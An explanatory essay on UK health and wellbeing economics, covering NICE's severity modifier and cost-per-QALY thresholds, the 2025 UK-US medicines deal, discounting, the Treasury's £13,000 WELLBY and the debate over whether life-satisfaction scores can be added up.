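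The modifier replaced a rule for treatments at the end of life. Under that rule, committees could accept about £50,000 per QALY gained if patients had less than two years to live and the drug gave them at least three more months. The breast cancer drug would apparently have qualified, based on its trial figures. A weight of 1.2 raised the old upper limit of £30,000 only to £36,000, and breast cancer charities blamed the new rule for the refusal. But the end-of-life rule would have given no extra weight to a treatment for the 30-year-old with a chronic disease.

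The weight can easily decide the outcome. If a drug costs £30,000 more than current treatment and adds 0.6 QALYs, each QALY costs £50,000. A weight of 1.2 reduces that to about £41,700, and a weight of 1.7 to £29,400. A company therefore has good reason to argue that patients do very badly on existing treatment, particularly when its estimate of how badly they do is just short of the cutoff for a higher weight.

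Evidence on public preferences supports the idea of a severity modifier better than it supports the specific numbers. In a survey of 4,118 British adults that Linley and Hughes published in 2013, respondents favoured giving priority to severe disease but did not support a special premium for the end of life. That is a reason to prefer the severity modifier to the end-of-life rule it replaced, but it doesn't show that the first cutoff should be 12 QALYs or that the top weight should be 1.7. NICE chose the weights so that the new rule would cost the health service about as much as the old one. The ABPI, which represents the drug industry, wants a more generous modifier, and its *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions* cites research on public preferences.

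NICE's severity modifier gives extra weight to the health that severely ill patients gain from a new drug, but not to the health that other severely ill patients lose when the money for it comes out of their care.

### What a threshold should represent

If the NHS has a fixed budget, money for a new drug has to come from other care. The standard argument is that the threshold should equal the cost at which that other care produces a QALY. The drug's effect on the population's health is then:

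Net QALYs = QALYs gained from the drug − (extra cost / cost per QALY of the care it displaces)

Suppose a drug costs an extra £3 million and adds 100 QALYs, which just meets a limit of £30,000 per QALY. If the care it displaces would have produced a QALY for every £15,000, other patients lose 200 QALYs, for a net loss of 100.

In 2015, the health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York produced the best-known estimate of the cost of displaced care. They compared spending on each type of disease in different parts of England with deaths from it, allowing for differences in need. They then converted the effect of spending on deaths into QALYs and got about £13,000 per QALY. The conversion is a weak point because much of NHS care, such as replacing hips or treating depression, is mainly meant to improve lives rather than prevent deaths.

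Later work has not brought the figure closer to NICE's threshold. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* gives a range of £5,000 to £15,000 for the York estimates, and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) uses £15,000 in its impact assessments. DHSC therefore assumes that the NHS can produce a QALY for half what NICE has been willing to pay.

*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026) cites an estimate that the new medicines NICE approved between 2000 and 2020 provided 3.75 million QALYs, while the same money would have provided five million QALYs to other patients. This result is sensitive to the assumed cost of the displaced care. At £15,000 per QALY, five million QALYs correspond to £75 billion of spending. If displaced care had cost £20,000 per QALY, the same spending would have displaced 3.75 million QALYs, the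 same number the medicines provided.

*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a reply to Cross and colleagues, criticises this use of the York figures and points out that nobody observes the lost health. The estimates assume that the budget will not grow to cover the cost, and that hospitals under pressure will cut care of average value, though they might find something less useful to cut. The estimates also ignore that a drug's price often falls by more than 90% after its patent expires, while the NHS continues to get the benefit.

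The objection about patents is strong for a drug that the NHS would otherwise never have had, but weaker for one that would have arrived anyway at a lower price. Hospitals may well protect their most valuable services when they make cuts, but they would have to choose much better than they have in the past to bring the true figure up to £30,000. The York estimates are uncertain, though the reply concedes that the lower ones would make the losses larger.

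### The threshold becomes a term of trade

On 1 December 2025, the British and American governments announced a deal on medicines. Its text, the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Arrangement between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), commits the UK to raising NICE's threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 and paying 25% more for new medicines. The UK must also double its spending on new medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP by 2036 and limit the rebates it collects from drug companies. In return, the United States promises not to put certain tariffs on British medicines until January 2029, as long as the main British companies keep to their pricing agreements with the US government.

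NICE had always set its own threshold. Regulations that took effect on 24 March 2026 let the health secretary set it by order instead, and NICE no longer has to consult on the resulting changes. DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that most of the 203 responses to the government's consultation were unfavourable. Critics feared political interference, and 76% of respondents opposed dropping the duty to consult. The government replied that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new medicines, and that this is a matter for elected politicians.

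There is a case for having a minister take responsibility for the value judgments in health measurement, as Culyer, Lavers and Williams wanted as early as 1971. But a minister who takes responsibility for a number should also explain it. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, OHE asks whether any evidence lay behind the new range. The government's consultation-stage impact assessment gave the net value to society as "N/A".

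The government also said that NICE would keep control of its other methods. Yet the deal commits the UK to adopting the new 5-level EQ-5D, and NICE opened its consultation on the new value set in the same month that the text of the deal appeared. NICE had wanted better weights for years, so the deal did not create the policy, but it would have made it awkward for NICE to change its mind.

The industry's main argument for an increase was inflation. In *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, the ABPI calculates that the real value of the old threshold fell by 47% between 1999 and 2025, and that restoring it would require a range of about £38,000 to £57,000. But inflation justifies raising a threshold only if the threshold was set at the right level to begin with, and the York estimates suggest it was set too high. On that view, the case for an increase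 depends on whether the care displaced by new drugs has become more expensive per QALY.

NICE's transition plan made some decisions depend almost entirely on the number. In slides for companies, NICE (2025) said that it would hold back any refusal that the higher threshold might reverse. Once the change took effect, it would add £5,000 to the limit "automatically", without further discussion by the committee.

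### Who gains and who loses

NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and NICE (2026) expects the higher threshold to add three to five more. Patients who need those additional drugs benefit. But a company whose drug NICE would have approved at £30,000 per QALY can now try to charge £35,000. Patients taking that drug get no more health than before, and the extra £5,000 could have bought a third of a QALY elsewhere if other care costs £15,000 per QALY.

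On 19 November 2026, the ABPI published early data on the change and, according to *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026), concluded that access had improved. The 15,000 is a count of patients, in which someone who lives three months longer counts the same as someone who is cured. It cannot be compared with health lost elsewhere until someone estimates how much each patient gains.

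Andrews and Macaulay's *Have NICE's increased cost-effectiveness thresholds improved technology appraisal outcomes?* also found some improvement. NICE recommended 42.3% of the drugs in appraisals between 24 March and 25 June 2026, compared with 33.0% in 2025, and companies abandoned fewer appraisals. (These rates are far below NICE's 91%, probably because they include abandoned appraisals and leave out restricted approvals.) The sample is small, and NICE had held borderline cases until the new threshold took effect, which would have made the following months look better regardless.

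Cross and colleagues estimate that the whole deal will cost the NHS in England an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036, much more than the industry's figures suggest. They also estimate that it will lead to about 229,000 excess deaths, because the money will not be available for other care. Their analysis is independent of industry and government but not of the York estimates, because Claxton is one of its three authors.

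The reply objects that Cross and colleagues give the additional medicines no value. It applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors in England and gets 100,000 to 120,000 deaths, before adding any effect on social care. This result is meant to look absurd, but a pay rise that takes money from other care may really lead to deaths. The estimate is also somewhat inflated, because it assumes one death for every £153,000. Cross and colleagues do give that rate, but their total for the deal works out at about £195,000 per death, which would lower the estimate for the pay rises to roughly 77,000 to 92,000 deaths.

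The critics are right that 229,000 is not a net figure. A net figure would subtract the health that the extra spending buys, including through drugs that companies would otherwise have launched late in Britain or not at all. The number of such drugs is disputed. The reply cites industry figures showing that 59% of medicines launched worldwide between 2012 and 2021 were available in the UK, against 61% in Germany and 85% in the United States. NICE prefers a 2024 industry survey that ranked England sixth of 36 European countries for availability.

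Some of the deal's benefits are economic. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million project in Cambridge in 2025 and announced £300 million of British investment after the deal. The tariff exemption is now worth less, because a US Supreme Court ruling cut the threatened tariffs from 100% to 10% (BMJ Group, 2026). A government may reasonably trade some health for jobs or exports, but it cannot work out how much to trade from the cost per QALY gained.

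### Health in thirty years' time

NICE also has to decide how much a QALY counts if a patient gets it decades from now. It reduces future costs and QALYs by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate:

Present value = QALYs / (1 + discount rate)^years

At 3.5% a year, a QALY in thirty years counts as 0.36 today. At 3.0% it counts as 0.41.

The UK Treasury's standard discount rate was 3.5% from 2003, and in 2026 it announced a cut to 3.0%, with a review every five years. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* explains that the rate depends on how much people prefer things sooner, expected growth in consumption, and how much less an extra pound is worth to someone who is richer. In the old rate, impatience and the risk of catastrophe contributed 1.5 percentage points and expected growth contributed 2.

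The argument from growth applies better to money than to health. A pound may matter less to people in 2056 because they will be richer, but a year without pain presumably won't matter less. Hayden Holmes, one of the consortium's directors, adds that people cannot save health, and that many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier when they are old. The usual reason for discounting health anyway is consistency with costs. If NICE discounted costs but not QALYs, postponing a treatment would make it look cheaper but no less beneficial, so waiting another year would always seem better.

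Suppose a preventive treatment costs £13,000 now and saves one QALY in thirty years.

| Discount rate | Value today of the QALY | Cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.36 | £36,500 |
| 3.0% | 0.41 | £31,600 |
| 1.5% | 0.64 | £20,300 |

The treatment falls outside the new threshold range at a 3.5% discount rate but within it at 3.0%. For treatments like this one, the Treasury's half-point cut would help almost as much as the increase in the threshold. NICE already allows a 1.5% rate in a few cases, mainly for treatments that restore people to near-full health for a very long time who would otherwise die or have a very poor quality of life.

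A lower discount rate would also affect the severity modifier, because NICE discounts the QALYs in the shortfall tests. For example, a condition might lower the health weight of someone with forty years to live from 0.9 to 0.35. Her absolute shortfall would be 11.7 QALYs at 3.5% and 12.7 at 3.0%. The cutoff is 12, so at the lower rate NICE would multiply the QALYs from her treatment by 1.2. The Treasury's decision does not settle what NICE should do, partly because, as Holmes says, it is unclear what NICE's rate is based on.

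### Who can press for an exception

Most of these adjustments address a real fault in the QALY. The severity modifier gives more weight to health gains for people who are losing the most health, and a committee can listen to deaf patients when the EQ-5D doesn't capture the benefit of a hearing aid. For ultra-rare diseases, where companies have few patients to study or sell to, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY gained. But an exception gives companies a reason to try to qualify their drugs for it. Many respondents to the government's consultation complained about the "cliff edge" between the ordinary threshold and the one for ultra-rare diseases.

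Industry may next press for broader ministerial powers. In the same consultation, 62% of respondents representing businesses opposed limiting the minister's new power to the threshold, and some respondents wanted ministers to be able to lower the discount rate too. The trade arrangement sets up a working group of officials and companies whose remit includes different thresholds for different medicines. In July 2026, the government also agreed goals with NICE on how its work should support economic growth.

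Patients who lose care because the NHS spends money on a new drug have much less chance to argue their case than the patients who need the drug. Someone who needs a new cancer drug knows which appraisal matters to her, and a charity or the manufacturer will argue for it. Someone whose hip operation comes six months late will probably never connect the delay with a drug that NICE approved. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that "Nobody likes to talk about who loses", although NICE's job is to consider that question. Pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026) reports that the chairs of six parliamentary committees requested a National Audit Office investigation of the deal in September 2026. NICE could make the losses easier to see by publishing, with each approval, an estimate of the QALYs that other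 patients will lose. It could calculate this by dividing the drug's extra cost by the £15,000 per QALY that the health department already uses, though confidential prices would force it to publish the total for several drugs at once.

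## How did life satisfaction become a unit used by the UK Treasury?

NICE mostly compares health treatments. The UK Treasury also has to judge spending on youth clubs, flood defences and help for people out of work, and QALYs would not capture much of the benefit. A widower who sees nobody for weeks at a time may truthfully answer "no problems" to all five questions on the EQ-5D. So may a woman who has just lost her job, or a man who avoids the local park where he was mugged, unless the experience has left them anxious or depressed.

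Surveys of life satisfaction pick up problems such as unemployment and loneliness. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) cites research in which unemployed people in the UK scored 0.46 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 than people in work, after researchers adjusted for income and health. Their scores stayed low for as long as they were out of work. People who were "hardly ever" lonely scored about 0.7 points higher than those who were "occasionally" lonely, though it is unclear how much of that gap loneliness causes.

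The other argument for using life satisfaction is that people are poor at predicting what will make their lives better. This problem affects more than health weights. Economists often value a park or a quiet street by asking people what they would pay for it, or by looking at how much more they pay for houses nearby. With life satisfaction data, researchers can compare people who have been through a flood with similar people who haven't, without asking anyone to imagine a flood. Respondents need not know that the study is about floods, so they have less opportunity to exaggerate in the hope of getting a flood wall.

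### From a survey question to official guidance

The British government began collecting national wellbeing statistics under David Cameron. In April 2011, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) added four questions to its Annual Population Survey, which covers more than 300,000 adults a year. One of them became the basis of the WELLBY: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The other three ask how worthwhile people find the things they do, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday.

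A WELLBY is a one-point change in the answer to the life satisfaction question, for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = number of people × change in life satisfaction × years

One person whose life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7 for a year gains one WELLBY, and ten people who each rise by 0.1 for a year gain one between them. Whether scores can be added across people like this is disputed. The Treasury chose life satisfaction partly because many surveys already included it. It also expected people's answers to reflect both how they feel and how their lives compare with their hopes.

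Cameron's government also set up the What Works Centre for Wellbeing in 2014 to gather evidence on what improves people's lives. *What next for 'what works'?* (Hey, 2025) traces the centre to a recommendation by a commission on wellbeing and policy. The centre's patron was Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service who wanted wellbeing to be central to government decisions.

The economist Richard Layard, of the London School of Economics, wanted to judge all public spending by the wellbeing it produced per pound. His colleagues Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel worked out how this might be done, and the word "WELLBY" first appeared in print in 2020, in a paper by Frijters and others. Under Layard's plan, officials would fund the most cost-effective programmes first. They would not need to set a price for a WELLBY in advance, because the cost per WELLBY of the last programme they could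 afford would imply one, much as a fixed health budget implies a threshold for the QALY.

In *Wellbeing discussion paper*, MacLennan and Stead (2021) set this plan aside because it would have changed how the government allocates its entire budget. They were government economists who also helped write the official guidance. They had to fit wellbeing into the Treasury's existing cost-benefit analysis, where officials express costs and benefits in pounds, so they needed a monetary value for a WELLBY.

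The 2018 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging policies, already discussed wellbeing. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*, the Treasury expanded its advice on wellbeing in 2020. It published the supplementary guidance with the price of a WELLBY in July 2021.

### What the Treasury allows

Analysts are supposed to try other valuation methods before the WELLBY. If the government already has an agreed way to value an effect, such as QALYs for health or the Home Office's figures for crime, they should use that. Otherwise they should look for a market price, or for choices that reveal what people are willing to give up for the effect. They can use life satisfaction when none of these exists, or when people probably misjudge what is good for them.

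HM Treasury considers the method suitable for lasting changes that people would notice, such as aircraft noise or a weekly social group. It is unsuitable for a slight improvement in road safety, which may save lives without changing anyone's life satisfaction, and it does not capture the value people place on the existence of an ancient wood they never visit. A trip to the cinema is too brief to change most people's life satisfaction, yet some early studies valued each visit at about £50, which MacLennan and Stead give as an example of an unrealistically high figure.

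The Treasury also sets a standard for evidence. It has most confidence in randomised trials and natural experiments, where chance or an outside event decides who is affected. It has less confidence in surveys that compare people at a single point in time, and "almost no confidence" in very small trials of trivial interventions.

A further risk is counting the same benefit twice. The Treasury gives the example of a youth programme that 10,000 people join and 40% complete. Each person who completes it gains 0.4 points of life satisfaction for a year, worth 0.4 × £13,000 = £5,200, or £20.8 million in total. Some of them later find jobs, and analysts can add the wellbeing that comes with having a job. But they cannot also add a lasting benefit from volunteering, because finding a job may be how the volunteering helped. They could use any estimate of the QALYs participants gained to check the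 WELLBY figure, but not add it to that figure.

Analysts don't need to put a price on wellbeing if it covers everything a programme is meant to achieve. In another of the Treasury's invented examples, doctors can refer patients in deprived areas to one of two wellbeing programmes.

| Programme | Cost per person | Average gain over the year | Cost per WELLBY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of support | £2,000 | 0.63 | about £3,200 |
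| Twelve weeks of group activity | £550 | 0.55 | £1,000 |

The group activity does slightly less for each patient but is much cheaper. With £100,000, the health service could give 50 people the first programme and produce about 32 WELLBYs, or give 181 people the group activity and produce about 100. The group activity is therefore the better buy, but the Treasury needs to put a price on a WELLBY to judge whether either programme is worth funding.

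### Where the £13,000 comes from

The Treasury recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The central figure is the midpoint of two estimates from quite different methods.

**The low figure starts from the QALY.** The Green Book valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, which MacLennan and Stead updated to £70,158 for 2019. They then worked out how many points of life satisfaction a QALY covers. People without health problems report an average of about 8. For the other end they needed the score at which life would be no better than being dead, and they assumed that this was 1. A year in full health is therefore worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs:

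£70,158 / 7 = £10,023 per WELLBY

Little evidence supports the assumed score of 1. A small British study had found a score of about 2, which would raise the price to £11,693 (£70,158 / 6).

The conversion of one QALY into seven WELLBYs is reliable only at the two ends of the scale. ONS data show that people who call their health "very bad" have an average life satisfaction of about 5. On a straight line between the two ends, that corresponds to a health weight of (5 − 1) / 7 = 0.57, but the EQ-5D value sets give some very ill people weights near or below zero. Curing such a person could therefore add a whole QALY, which converts to seven WELLBYs, while a survey of similar patients before and after treatment might find a gain of only three. This gap probably has the same causes as the gap between patients' and the public's health weights.

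**The high figure starts from income.** If researchers know how much a given rise in income adds to life satisfaction, they can calculate how much money would be as good as one extra point. Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so economists usually assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income:

life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

Here b measures how strongly income affects satisfaction, and a covers everything else. For small changes, the price of a WELLBY is income divided by b. MacLennan and Stead used a value for b of 1.96, which means that a 1% rise in income adds about 0.02 points. Average earnings in 2019 were £30,673, so:

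£30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649 per WELLBY

They rounded this up to £16,000. The 1.96 came from an experiment by the economist Daniel Fujiwara in which 282 people each made ten choices between two options. That is a small sample for a number used to help value policies for a whole country.

### Why income is a poor yardstick

MacLennan and Stead could have chosen very different values for b. The prices below use the same average earnings.

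| Evidence | Value of b | Implied price of a WELLBY |
|---|---|---|
| British adults followed from age 34 to 42 | 0.13 | £236,000 |
| Swedish lottery winners, years later | 0.35 to 0.50 | £61,000 to £88,000 |
| East Germans after reunification | 0.50 | £61,000 |
| British lottery winners, soon after | 1.7 | £18,000 |
| Fujiwara's choice experiment | 1.96 | £16,000 |

The highest price is about fifteen times the lowest. At £88,000, raising someone's life satisfaction by one point for a year would be worth more than keeping them alive in full health for that year.

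Ordinary surveys can't isolate income's effect on life satisfaction, because satisfied people may earn more, and intelligence or health may affect both income and satisfaction. People may also hardly notice a gradual change in their pay. Lotteries avoid the first two problems because chance decides who wins. But the Swedish study looked at wins of over $100,000, long after people had got used to them. Most policies change people's lives by much less. The study also measured gains, and people usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The British study used smaller wins and more immediate effects, but it relied on people who reported having won, and its data date from 2002.

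Comparisons with other people make the effect of income even harder to interpret. If a pay rise makes one worker more satisfied and his colleagues less so, the total effect is smaller than the effect measured in that worker alone. Dividing by that smaller effect would give a higher price for a WELLBY.

The long-run Swedish results are arguably the best evidence of what money does for people's lives, and MacLennan and Stead concede that experience may be a "truer" guide than prediction. They rejected values based on those results largely because the values would not fit the government's existing prices, which reflect what people say they would pay. This makes the WELLBY a hybrid of the two kinds of utility that Kahneman distinguished. The Treasury measures a programme's effects by how people rate their lives afterwards, because people predict badly, but it sets the price by what they expect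 to be worth paying for. The £70,158 for a QALY also comes from surveys of willingness to pay. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) warns that such surveys "can be unreliable", yet both ends of the WELLBY's price range depend on them.

A practical reason for seeking consistency was that departments would have an incentive to describe health programmes as wellbeing programmes if the government valued the same improvement at £10,000 when it came from a clinic and £80,000 when it came from a community centre. But using the official value of a QALY does not make the WELLBY consistent with NHS spending. The health department assumes that the NHS can produce a QALY for £15,000, or about £2,100 per WELLBY at seven WELLBYs per QALY. A community programme that costs £10,000 per WELLBY would pass the Treasury's test, although the same money might produce nearly five times as many WELLBYs in the NHS.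 The test shows only whether a programme's benefits exceed its costs, so many programmes could pass it without being the best use of the money.

The Treasury applies the same price to everyone, whatever their income, and to both gains and losses. For changes larger than half a point, it suggests also trying a formula that reflects how extra income matters less to people as they get richer. Under the formula, for someone with an income of £30,673, a gain of one point is worth about £12,300 and a loss of one point about £20,400. MacLennan and Stead did not want to use it routinely, partly because one person's loss of 0.7 points would then count as worse than a loss of 0.1 points for each of seven people, and they doubted that society sees it that way.

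### What one programme is worth

Suppose a council spends £2 million on a weekly club for 500 isolated people, and their life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points for two years.

500 × 0.3 × 2 = 300 WELLBYs

At £13,000 per WELLBY, the benefit is £3.9 million, or between £3.0 million and £4.8 million across the Treasury's range. The 2021 guidance discounts future WELLBYs at 1.5% a year, which would reduce the second year's benefit by only about £29,000. The programme seems to be worth nearly twice what it cost.

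The answer depends far more on what happened to the members than on the exact price.

| What the council finds | WELLBYs | Value at £13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is 0.3 in both years | 300 | £3.9 million |
| The gain falls to 0.1 in the second year | 200 | £2.6 million |
| Similar people who did not join also rose by 0.2 in both years | 100 | £1.3 million |
| The same, and the remaining gain disappears after the first year | 50 | £0.65 million |

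In the last two rows the club costs more than it is worth, even at £16,000 per WELLBY. Gains in life satisfaction often fade. People get used to promotions and higher incomes, though they adapt little to unemployment or noise, and the benefits of volunteering seem to last as long as they keep doing it. The only way to find out whether the club's benefits last is to ask the members again later.

The council can easily make the mistake in the third row if it surveys only club members. People often join a club when life is going badly, perhaps after a bereavement, and many would have recovered somewhat without it. An AI company would have the same problem if it surveyed people when they began using a companion chatbot and again six months later. To measure the chatbot's effect, it would need a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random.

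### How much the government uses it

The OECD reports that the method "has been widely applied" across the British government. The most prominent example is the 2022 levelling up strategy for reducing regional inequality. Officials estimated that raising life satisfaction in the lowest-scoring quarter of places to the UK average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion. Dividing those figures by £10,000 and £16,000 per WELLBY gives about 5.7 million WELLBYs in both cases, so the range reflects uncertainty about the monetary value of a WELLBY, but not about whether any policy could achieve the increase. An estimate of what success would be worth is much less useful to a minister than knowing what a particular scheme would do.

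The culture department has commissioned research that uses the method to value the effects of culture and heritage. The Wellbeing Analysis Board, a group of analysts from different departments, meets regularly to share findings. These examples suggest that the WELLBY has become a familiar tool among government analysts, but they do not show that it has often changed a decision.

The case that the Treasury describes in most detail is a study that the water company Anglian Water commissioned in 2018, which linked the ONS survey to records of floods. Sewage flooding inside a home reduced life satisfaction by 0.508 points for six months, which HM Treasury converts to £145,220 per property. When the company's customers were asked what they would pay to avoid such a flood, their answers implied a value of £101,500. The Treasury suggests that the gap may arise because the customer survey asked about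 a hypothetical risk, while the wellbeing study covered people who had actually been flooded.

However, one person's loss of 0.508 points for half a year comes to 0.508 × 0.5 × £13,000 = £3,302. The value per property is about 44 times as large, and the number of people in a typical home explains only a small part of that difference. Most of the total must therefore come from further steps in the calculation, for which the Treasury refers readers to the company's own study. An official who saw only the final figure could not tell how much of it came from people's answers about their lives.

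**The price in today's money.** The Treasury has not replaced the £13,000. Analysts are expected to update it themselves:

new value = old value × growth in prices × (growth in GDP per person)^1.3

Each growth term is a ratio, so 25% inflation counts as 1.25. If prices had risen by 25% since 2019 and real GDP per person had not changed, a WELLBY would be worth £16,250. The last term raises the price as people get richer, because an extra pound then matters less to them, so they would give up more pounds for the same improvement in their lives.

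The ONS asks its questions only of people aged 16 and over, and the high figure depends on earnings, which children don't have. Researchers have proposed a separate children's WELLBY. It would need a question that children of different ages understand in the same way, and a decision on whether a point for a child is worth the same as a point for an adult. Charities have for years asked children to rate parts of their lives from 0 to 10, so deciding what a point is worth is probably harder than finding a question.

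The What Works Centre for Wellbeing closed on 30 April 2024. In its *Statement of closure* (2023), the centre explained that its original grants had ended and that no department had lead responsibility for wellbeing. One of its founding trustees, a former Treasury official, was delighted that wellbeing had reached the Green Book but thought it dangerous to convert it into money. He had once proposed a test of whether the idea had taken hold: would a politician defend a policy that reduced incomes on the grounds that it improved wellbeing? In NPC's *In praise of the defunct What Works Centre for Wellbeing* (2024), he judged that no British politician had yet passed this test.

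The Treasury kept the WELLBY when it shortened and rewrote the Green Book in February 2026. The new edition defines the unit the same way but gives no monetary value for it, and refers readers to the supplementary guidance. On 23 June 2026, an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing, and she offered a meeting with a minister but did not announce an update.

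### Keeping the indicators separate

New Zealand's Treasury tracks health, housing, safety, life satisfaction and other indicators separately instead of combining them into a single total. It does this through its Living Standards Framework, which What Works Wellbeing says it helped to shape. If a new motorway raised incomes but made nearby homes noisier, a minister would see both effects, whereas a single WELLBY figure could obscure the noise. MacLennan and Stead accept that separate measures are better at showing why people's wellbeing is low and who needs help. But the minister still has to decide whether to build the motorway, and either decision implies a view about how much noise the extra income is worth. Separate indicators don't require her to state that view as a number, which the people living beside the road could then dispute.

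## Can life-satisfaction scores be added up?

A council's weekly club that raises 500 people's life satisfaction by 0.3 points for two years produces 300 WELLBYs. That total makes sense only if a point always represents the same amount of wellbeing, which requires three assumptions:

- **Equal steps.** Going from 3 to 4 improves a life as much as going from 7 to 8.
- **The same scale for everyone.** Two people who both answer 6 are doing equally well.
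- **The same scale over time.** Someone who answers 6 this year and 6 next year is doing equally well in both.

The council's total could be wrong in three ways. If a step near the bottom of the scale matters more than one near the top, the total undervalues help for very unhappy people. If some members spread their answers more widely than others, their gains get extra weight. And if members come to expect less from life, they may report higher scores without being better off.

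Caspar Kaiser, an economist at the University of Warwick, told a workshop in March 2026 that roughly the same concerns apply to QALYs, DALYs and income as to life-satisfaction scores. He said people worry less about those measures because they are older (The Unjournal, *Workshop Summary*, 2026).

### Whether the steps are equal

Suppose both people in group A answer 6, while the two people in group B answer 3 and 8. Group A has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. Squaring the scores first gives group B the higher average, 36.5 against 36. Squaring keeps the answers in the same order but changes the distances between them, so the step from 3 to 4 becomes 7 units and the step from 7 to 8 becomes 15. A survey shows which answers are higher, but not how far apart they are.

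Bond and Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that, without further assumptions, this makes it almost impossible to say which of two groups is happier on average. One of their examples comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave vouchers to families in public housing so they could move to areas with less poverty.

| Answer | Families who moved | Comparable families without a voucher |
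|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Pretty happy | 56.4% | 47.0% |
| Not too happy | 17.4% | 28.8% |

Families who moved gave the top answer more often and the bottom answer less often than families who stayed, but they weren't necessarily happier on average. "Very happy" has no upper limit, so those who stayed could have the higher average if some of their very happy people were far happier than the very happy people who moved. Perhaps moving helped most families, while a few lost neighbours who had made them extremely happy.

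Researchers could rule this out from the answers alone only if, among other conditions, nobody in the happier group chose the lowest category and nobody in the other group chose the highest. Bond and Lang (2018) checked nine well-known findings in an empirical appendix, and none met the conditions.

Researchers usually assume instead that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang asked what would happen if true happiness were a stretched version of the bell-curve score h:

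true happiness = e^(c × h)

A larger c stretches the top of the scale more. A few very high scores then pull up the average, which favours the group whose scores are more spread out. If that group had the lower average to begin with, it draws level when:

c = 2 × (difference in means) / (difference in variances)

In British data on people who became disabled, life satisfaction had a mean of 4.41 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 5.29 in the years without a disability, and a mean of 3.45 and a variance of 6.65 in the years with one. Average happiness in the two groups of years is therefore equal when c = 2 × 0.96 / 1.36 = 1.41, and with any stronger stretch it is higher in the years with a disability. Such a stretch is an extreme assumption, because a c of 0.65 would already make disabled people's happiness as lopsided as the distribution of wealth in the United States. Bond and Lang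 had no difficulty believing that disability lowers average happiness on a broad range of scales.

Other findings change much more easily.

| Finding under a bell curve | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Married men are happier than single men | Stretching the top reverses it, with happiness less lopsided than American incomes |
| Families who moved to areas with less poverty are happier | Stretching the top reverses it, again with happiness less lopsided than incomes |
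| A point of unemployment does 1.7 times as much harm as a point of inflation | A mild stretch at the top makes them equally harmful, and a strong one makes unemployment look beneficial |
| Nigeria is the fifth happiest of 59 countries | It comes first if the top is stretched strongly, and last if the bottom is |

Some of this disagreement is about ethics. Treating steps at the bottom of the scale as larger has the same effect as giving more weight to gains for the least happy people. Miles Kimball, an economist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told the workshop that choosing a curve therefore partly means choosing how much to dislike inequality. Even if researchers proved that every step was equal, a minister could still decide that moving someone from 3 to 4 should count for more than moving someone from 7 to 8.

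### How uneven people's scales are

A mathematically possible way of stretching the scale may not plausibly describe how people answer surveys. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argued that people space their answers roughly evenly. In German data, they found that reversing the direction of a result by stretching the scale was impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

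They also showed that changing the spacing can reverse a result only if one group has more people at or above some cutoffs and the other group has more at or above others. Group A has more people than group B at 4 or above but fewer at 7 or above, so the spacing determines which group comes out ahead. If group B's answers were 3 and 6 instead, group A would have at least as many people at or above every cutoff, and no change in spacing could put group B ahead.

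People's later behaviour gives some evidence on whether satisfaction scores are evenly spaced. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations of people in three countries, collected over four decades. People who gave lower scores to their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods were more likely to leave them later, and the chance of leaving fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point. A single score also predicted leaving better than a combined set of economic and social variables. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

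These results show that the scores contain real information, but are weaker evidence that the steps between scores are equal. Quitting might become likely only when someone is very unhappy, and uneven steps on the scale could make that relationship look like a straight line. Most of the evidence also concerns satisfaction with one part of life, while a WELLBY uses satisfaction with life as a whole.

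Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people about the steps directly. Respondents in Britain and the United States first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number and moved the sliders until the gaps matched what they had meant by the numbers. The sliders started in random positions, so that a ready-made even scale would not influence anyone. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised each person's answer as:

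unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation

Zero means all the gaps are equal, and 1 means a single gap takes up the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

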